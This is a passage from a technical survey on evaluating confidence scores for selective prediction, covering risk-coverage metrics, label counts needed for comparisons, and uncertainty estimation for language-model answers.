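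DS-AURC is optimistic because it uses the test labels to pick the best thresholds. Adding a second score can never make DS-AURC worse, since the user could set that score's threshold to accept everything. Even pairing softmax response with itself, which adds no information, lowered the value from 0.3681 to 0.3676.

In practice, the user has to fix both thresholds in advance. Li and colleagues chose thresholds for ReAct and softmax response using CIFAR-10 photographs as the foreign images, then tested them with handwritten digits. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of ordinary images that the user accepts and the network classifies correctly.

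| Rule | F1, thresholds fixed in advance | F1, best thresholds for the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response only | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct only | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Two scores still did better than one by at least 1.1 points. But fixing the thresholds in advance made the pair 5.9 points worse, so the choice of thresholds mattered more than adding the second score.

Li and colleagues also use DS-AURC to compare training methods. CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another and mixes their labels, gave slightly higher accuracy than ordinary training and better detection of handwritten digits, but a worse AURC on ordinary photographs. Ordinary training had the better DS-AURC in their example, but the ranking depends on the second score. With KLM, the score used in the example, ordinary training was also ahead on the full collection of very different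 foreign images (0.351 against 0.391), but CutMix was ahead on that collection with a nearest-neighbour distance (0.312 against 0.335).

Better training helped at least as much as adding any second score. SURE+, Li and colleagues' training recipe of strong image augmentation, a modified optimizer and averaged weights, raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax response alone, its DS-AURC was 0.314 on very different foreign images, about the same as for Gram with ordinary training, and 0.173 on similar foreign images, well below the best pair's 0.196.

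DS-AURC also depends on how many foreign images the benchmark includes. If the example above had twice as many, the same thresholds would accept about ten of them, and the risk would rise from 12.3% to 18.6%. A benchmark with many more foreign images than a user will encounter therefore overstates how much detecting them matters for that user.

### How many labels a comparison needs

Many of the differences in these tables are small, so it helps to know how large a difference must be before it means anything. Take two scores for one classifier with error rate $e$, and suppose that an error's position in the two rankings typically differs by a fraction $d$ of the test set. On $N$ labelled inputs, the standard error of the difference in AUGRC is roughly

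$$d\sqrt{\frac{e}{N}}.$$

With $e = 0.05$, $d = 0.05$ and 10,000 inputs, the standard error is about 0.0001. A true difference of 0.0002 needs about 12,500 labelled inputs to reach two standard errors, and a difference of 0.00002 needs about 1.25 million. The gap of 0.00003 between fourth and seventh place on BREEDS, measured on 9,000 photographs, is far too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

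Kuboyama studies a narrower question, which is how many labels in a given test set someone must read before the winner on that set is certain. For two scores whose rankings are unrelated to each other and to the errors, the answer has three parts when the test set is large:

- No procedure can succeed with fewer than about a quarter of the labels. Inputs whose positions differ by more than half the test set make up a quarter of all inputs but carry half of the total difference between the rankings. The labels on those inputs are the fewest that could settle the result.
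- With hindsight, about half of the labels turn out to be enough.
- A person who doesn't know in advance which labels matter has to read nearly all of them.

Real scores agree with each other more than this, which somewhat reduces the number of labels needed. In Kuboyama's ten comparisons of scores for image classifiers, 34% to 67% of the labels would have been enough to identify the winner in hindsight, but the procedure always needed more than two-thirds. These figures apply only to the winner on one test set, and even a certain winner there can lose on another.

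### The cost of picking the winner

If a researcher tries many scores and reports the best, the reported result will on average overstate how good that score is, because the top result is usually partly luck. With 13 equally good scores and independent measurement errors, the best will look better than it is by about 1.7 standard errors on average. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because the scores rank the same mistakes and so share most of their measurement error.

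One of Kuboyama's experiments compared the ordinary confidence of decision trees and logistic regressions with the score from a second model trained to predict their errors. In 54 comparisons, ordinary confidence won 35, the trained score won 17 and two were ties. Always using ordinary confidence gave an average AUGRC of 0.0471, and using the winner of each comparison lowered it to 0.0438. Kuboyama points out that using the winner could not have made the average worse, because the same labels were used to pick the winner and to measure its performance.

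The problem grows when users can choose flexible acceptance rules as well as scores. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, consider a vendor who claims that at least one rule from a fixed list meets a standard, such as accepting 90% of inputs with at most 10% errors. An auditor who wants to refute the claim must rule out every rule on the list. Each rule accepts inputs whose scores fall in up to $K$ intervals. If the required coverage is $\kappa$ and every rule misses the error target by at least $\gamma$, the number of labelled examples that the auditor needs is, up to logarithmic factors,

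$$\frac{K(1-\kappa)}{\kappa\gamma^2}.$$

This holds for small $\gamma$ and large $K$. Doubling the number of intervals doubles the penalty, because more intervals make it easier to find a rule that happens to leave out the errors in the sample. The penalty is lower when the standard requires high coverage, because there is less freedom in what to reject. In simulations with four intervals, the extra penalty compared with a single interval was 4.4 times as large at 50% coverage as at 90%.

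The problem is much milder in a benchmark that compares a dozen fixed scores. As with any tuning, the remedy is to choose the score, its settings and the threshold on one set of labels and report the result on another.

### What can be said against AUGRC

Luo and colleagues defend AURC's heavy weight on confident errors, and their argument is also an objection to AUGRC. Traub and colleagues partly answer this objection by recommending selective risk when the threshold is known and a partial AUGRC when some coverages are irrelevant.

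They replaced AURC because selective risk describes only predictions that the user has already accepted, whereas a general benchmark should count the risk for any input. Costs give a more concrete reason. If a wrong answer costs $C_w$ and a human review costs $C_r$, the expected cost per input at coverage $c$ is

$$C_w\,G(c) + C_r\,(1-c),$$

where $G(c)$ is the generalized risk. At any given coverage, the review cost is the same for every score. For a user who is equally likely to choose any coverage, the score with the lower AUGRC therefore has the lower expected cost. Few users are in that position, so the cost formula supports generalized risk more strongly than it supports averaging over all coverages.

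The ConfidNet example raises a different concern. AUGRC and AURC each fix how much accuracy counts relative to ranking quality, and the reader can't see this weighting from a single number. Reporting accuracy and failure AUROC next to either metric solves the problem.

### Matching the metric to the question

| Practical question | Suitable metric |
|---|---|
| The classifier is fixed, and the coverage is undecided. Which score ranks its errors best? | Failure AUROC or AUGRC, which give the same order |
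| The classifier is fixed, and the user will accept only its most confident predictions. Which score is best? | Average selective risk over the relevant coverages, after checking the labels of the most confident errors |
| Which whole system is best, if the coverage is undecided? | AUGRC, with accuracy and failure AUROC alongside |
| Reviewers can handle 20% of inputs. How many errors will get through? | Selective risk at 80% coverage |
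| At most 1% of accepted predictions may be wrong. How many can the user accept? | Coverage at a threshold with a statistical guarantee |
| Errors and reviews have known costs. Which system is cheapest? | Expected cost, at a threshold chosen on separate data |
| Some inputs will be foreign. Is a second score worth adding? | Selective risk on a realistic mixture, with both thresholds fixed in advance |
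| Will people read the score as a probability? | Calibration error, in addition to a ranking metric |

Plotting the two scores' risk-coverage curves also helps when the coverage is undecided. If one curve lies below the other everywhere, AURC and AUGRC must agree on which score is better. If the curves cross, the score a user should prefer depends on which side of the crossing point their coverage falls.

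## The same comparison in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the question is multiple-choice, the answer can be a single letter, and softmax response (the largest softmax probability) works as it does for images. A free-text answer has no fixed list of classes, so each family of scores needs a substitute for that list.

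### Four scores for one answer

Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" and it answers "It is Canberra". For simplicity, let each word be one token.

In language models, the counterpart of softmax response is the answer probability, the product of the token probabilities. If the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.30, 0.95 and 0.80, the answer probability is 0.228. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) calls it maximum sequence probability, or MSP, an abbreviation also used for maximum softmax probability.

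Agreement among sampled answers takes the place of an ensemble. One such score is semantic entropy, which *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes as a three-step procedure:

1. Ask the question several times, drawing each token at random according to its probability.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning, usually by having a second model check whether each answer implies the other.
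3. Compute the entropy of the groups, using either the answers' probabilities or simply the share of answers in each group.

Suppose the five sampled answers are "Canberra", "Canberra", "It is Canberra", "Canberra, Australia" and "Sydney". Grouping them by meaning puts four answers in one group and one in another, so the entropy is 0.50. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.33. A simpler score is the average similarity between pairs of answers. Six of the ten pairs agree here, so the score is 0.6.

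All five samples come from one network, so they only approximate probabilities that the network already assigns. Unlike a deep ensemble, they can't average out random differences between training runs. If the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer, all five samples may be "Sydney", which makes the entropy zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five wrong answers share one meaning.

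A probe is a learned score, much like ConfidNet. The researcher has the model answer a set of questions, records whether each answer is right, stores the network's internal activations at the answer, and trains a small classifier to predict errors from those activations. For the Canberra question, the probe might give a 10% chance of error without further sampling.

The fourth score, which has no counterpart among image classifiers, is the confidence the model writes in its answer when the user asks for one, as in "It is Canberra. Confidence: 95". A related score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when the user asks whether a claim is true or false. *SeSE* (2025) uses P(True) as a baseline.

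### Wording and length

If the model had answered just "Canberra", with a probability of 0.50, the claim would be the same but the score would be more than twice as high. Every extra token multiplies the answer probability by a number below 1, so longer answers tend to get lower scores. This matters more for newer models, which, according to *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025), tend to write longer answers.

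The usual fix is to divide the logarithm of the answer's probability by the number of tokens, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. "It is Canberra" then scores 0.61 and "Canberra" still scores 0.50, so the longer answer now ranks higher. The predictable word "is" raises the longer answer's average without making the claim more likely to be right.

The user wants the total probability of all wordings that mean Canberra. Sampling estimates this directly, giving four out of five in the example, which is a good reason to draw the extra samples.

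### Errors in judging the answers

Benchmark images come with labels, but a person or program has to judge whether a text answer matches the reference answer. Many studies use word overlap. One common measure is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has shares of 1/6 and 1, which give a score of 0.29. The usual threshold is 0.5, so this correct answer counts as wrong.

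Such errors can make a useless score look good. For example, suppose there are four answers: a short right one, a long right one, a short wrong one and a long wrong one. A score that ranks answers only by how short they are has a failure AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. If word overlap marks the long right answer as wrong, only the short right answer still counts as right. It scores higher than both long answers and the same as the short wrong one, so the measured AUROC is 0.83.

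In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight confidence scores on real data, using seven ways of judging correctness, four models and four datasets. The ranking of the scores changed with the judging method. Answer length alone was competitive when they judged correctness by word overlap, but came last when they used another language model as the judge. Four people also checked each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them most closely.

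If a judge's errors are unrelated to the confidence score, they only add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5. If the errors and the score both depend on the same thing, such as answer length, the comparison is biased in favour of that score. Santilli and colleagues warn that the same bias can also arise when one model supplies both the score and the verdict.

### Scores that need no training

Hobelsberger and colleagues compared several scores on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, using 310 to about 1,000 questions per dataset. The table gives the failure AUROC for yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), reading comprehension (SQuAD), trivia (TriviaQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

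| Score | BoolQ | SQuAD | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 64.6% | 57.3% | 70.0% | 54.8% |
| Stated confidence, five answers | 63.6% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 73.6% |
| Agreement among five answers | – | 75.8% | 79.3% | – |
| Answer probability | 67.3% | 83.6% | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| Answer probability combined with agreement | 68.7% | 84.4% | 84.1% | 78.6% |

Answer probability beat agreement and stated confidence wherever they were compared. The combined score, CoCoA, multiplies the negative logarithm of the answer probability by the average dissimilarity between the answer and ten samples. It gained at most 1.4 percentage points and lost 5.2 on GSM8K. It also shares a weakness of agreement scores. When all the samples agree, the product is close to zero no matter how improbable the answer was.

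The scores did not all rank the same answers, so their results are not fully comparable. On TriviaQA, the model was right 61.0% of the time in the run for answer probability and 51.0% in the run for agreement.

A larger comparison seems to favour agreement. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 16 scores on short answers from five models, covering trivia, mathematics and programming. Two agreement scores, Deg and EigV, came first overall, and answer probability came next. But the overall order averages seven metrics, three of which measure calibration. For one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, the TriviaQA results were:

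| Score | Failure AUROC | AURC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 67.6% | 0.775 | 0.524 |
| Answer probability, adjusted for length | 71.0% | 0.702 | 0.739 |
| Deg (agreement) | 69.9% | 0.731 | 0.503 |
| Stated confidence | 57.7% | 0.693 | 0.631 |

Length-adjusted probability did better than Deg on both metrics for ranking errors, and Deg did better only on calibration. An average that includes calibration is therefore a poor guide to choosing a score for rejecting wrong answers.

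*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) also found that no family of scores was best at both ranking and calibration on open-ended questions. So for short answers, a simple probability score is about as hard to beat without training as softmax response is for images, although the user may have to adjust it for length. Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so their users can only use agreement and stated confidence.

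### Probes

Probes improve on the baseline more than most learned scores did for images. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, tested a probe on nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used five multiple-choice datasets with 10,000 questions each. Each question had four options, so the baseline was softmax response over those options. Their probe measures how each layer's update changes the network's running result, for example whether it reinforces or contradicts the earlier layers. A logistic regression combines these measurements with softmax response.

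The probe had a better AURC in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset. These are the averages over the nine models:

| Dataset | Softmax response | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (CosmosQA) | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 0.130 | 0.109 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.211 | 0.165 |
| Dialogue replies (HaluDial) | 0.233 | 0.171 |
| Document summaries (HaluSum) | 0.342 | 0.174 |

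The gain was largest where softmax response did worst, as it was with CANARY for images. But the probe needs far more preparation than softmax response. Eusebi and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each model and dataset, using 8,000 labelled questions. In preliminary tests on a dataset left out of training, the probe beat softmax response in only some cases.

Probability scores do much worse when the model reasons step by step before answering. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *ChainUQ*. Length-adjusted probability had a failure AUROC of 40.5% to 59.8% on four datasets, close to chance. Most tokens in a long chain of reasoning carry little information about whether its conclusion is right, which may be why averaging over them works so badly. SAPLMA, an earlier probe, reached 60.4% to 74.9%, and the probe introduced in *ChainUQ* reached 62.5% to 75.9%. The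 researchers trained the probes on only one of the datasets, so some of what a probe learns carries over to the others.

Another language model judged which answers were right, for both training and testing the probes. A probe could therefore score well partly by learning the judge's systematic errors. The risk is greater in the second stage of ChainUQ, which adds the judge's verdicts on the reasoning steps. On the dataset used for training, this stage had a Brier score of 0.049, compared with 0.157 for an ordinary rescaling of the probe's output. Some of that improvement may come from errors the judge makes on both the steps and the conclusion.

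### Training a model to state its confidence

Stated confidence is usually too high. In Hobelsberger and colleagues' test on GSM8K, the model's average stated confidence was 98.8%, but only 65.1% of its answers were right. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in larger commercial models. On one fact-checking dataset, GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence had a calibration error of 39.4 percentage points.

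An overconfident model can still be useful for rejection if it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B barely did so after Luo and colleagues trained it only to answer correctly. Its average stated confidence was 1.00 on right answers and 0.98 on wrong ones. They then trained it with a reward based on AURC, which adds points for a right answer and subtracts the same number for a wrong one, with more points at stake the higher the answer's confidence ranks in the batch. After this training, the averages were 0.89 on right answers and 0.52 on wrong ones.

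Training for calibration instead of AURC gave a much lower calibration error (0.05 against 0.24) but a worse AURC (0.51 against 0.44). Even the model trained for AURC, which ranked its answers better, had limited practical value on medical exam questions. With a target accuracy of 75%, it answered only 3.0% of the test questions, about 38 of 1,273, and got 78.9% of those right.

### When errors have different costs

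AURC counts a wrong drug dose and a wrong film date as one error each. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a ranking by AURC can therefore reverse once the penalties for errors are included. In its scheme, a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one scores $-L$, where $L$ varies by question. Refusing a question that has an answer scores $-C_R$.

AURC depends only on the sequence of right and wrong answers in the confidence ranking, so swapping a minor error with a serious one leaves it unchanged. The user would still prefer the serious error to be lower in the ranking, where a threshold is more likely to reject it.

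To get a full reversal, take two questions on which an error costs 1 and 15. (Lei and colleagues' scale assigns 0.91 to a question about an obscure organism's symmetry and 14.56 to one about treating hand tremors.) Two systems are both more confident on the cheap question. System S gets the cheap question right and the costly one wrong, while system T does the opposite. If refusing costs nothing, the average value per question is:

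| Accepted answers | S: selective risk | S: value | T: selective risk | T: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Cheap question only | 0% | +0.5 | 100% | −0.5 |
| Both | 50% | −7 | 50% | 0 |

S has the better AURC, 0.25 against 0.75. But the area under the value curve is −1.5 for S and −0.25 for T, so T is better once costs count. More generally, suppose S errs on a question of cost $L_b$ at rank $s$, and T errs on one of cost $L_a$ at an earlier rank $r$. With everything else equal, AURC prefers S, but the value curve prefers T whenever

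$$1 + L_b > \frac{n - r + \frac12}{n - s + \frac12}\,(1 + L_a),$$

where $n$ is the number of questions. In the example, this is 16 > 6. The cost of refusing cancels out.

This formula uses the same weights as AUGRC. If every question has an answer and every error costs the same, the area under the value curve is a constant minus $(1+L)$ times AUGRC, so the two metrics give the same ranking. AUGRC with errors counted as 0 or 1 therefore ignores costs, as AURC does, although AUGRC's definition allows errors of different sizes.

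S and T make different mistakes, but a reversal can also occur between two confidence scores for the same answers. Suppose a model gives one right answer, one wrong answer with a penalty of 1 and one wrong answer with a penalty of 15. The first score ranks the right answer highest, then the error with the penalty of 15, then the other error. This ranking is perfect by failure AUROC and has an AURC of 0.39. The second score ranks the error with the penalty of 1 highest, then the right answer, then the other error, and its AURC is worse, at 0.72. But the second score has the larger area under the value curve, −0.94 compared with −2.28, because it ranks the error with the larger penalty last.

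The proof shows that reversals are possible but not how common they are. Lei and colleagues' main comparison of 20 models can't show this either, because it records only whether a model answered or refused, and a model should refuse half of the 15,000 questions. The costs are also uncertain. Language models estimated them by comparing questions four at a time, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with one by 25 human annotators.

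In a smaller test on two open models, Lei and colleagues compared confidence scores by the area under the value curve, rescaled from 0 to 100. Token probabilities raised the area by 1.1 to 6.8 points over a baseline that recorded only whether the model answered, and stated confidence raised it by 2.9 to 6.2 points. Agreement among five answers had effects ranging from a 1.5-point decrease to a 0.2-point increase. The gains from token probabilities were largest when the prompt also asked for a stated confidence.

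Calibration also affects the ranking when errors carry different losses. An answer with probability $p$ of being right and loss $L$ if wrong has an expected value of $p - (1-p)L$, and the user should accept it when this is at least $-C_R$. An answer with $p = 0.9$ and $L = 15$ has an expected value of −0.6, so it should rank below one with $p = 0.7$ and $L = 1$, which has an expected value of 0.4. If an overconfident model reports 0.99 and 0.90 instead, the calculated values are 0.84 and 0.80, and the first answer wrongly ranks higher even though the two confidences are still in the right order.
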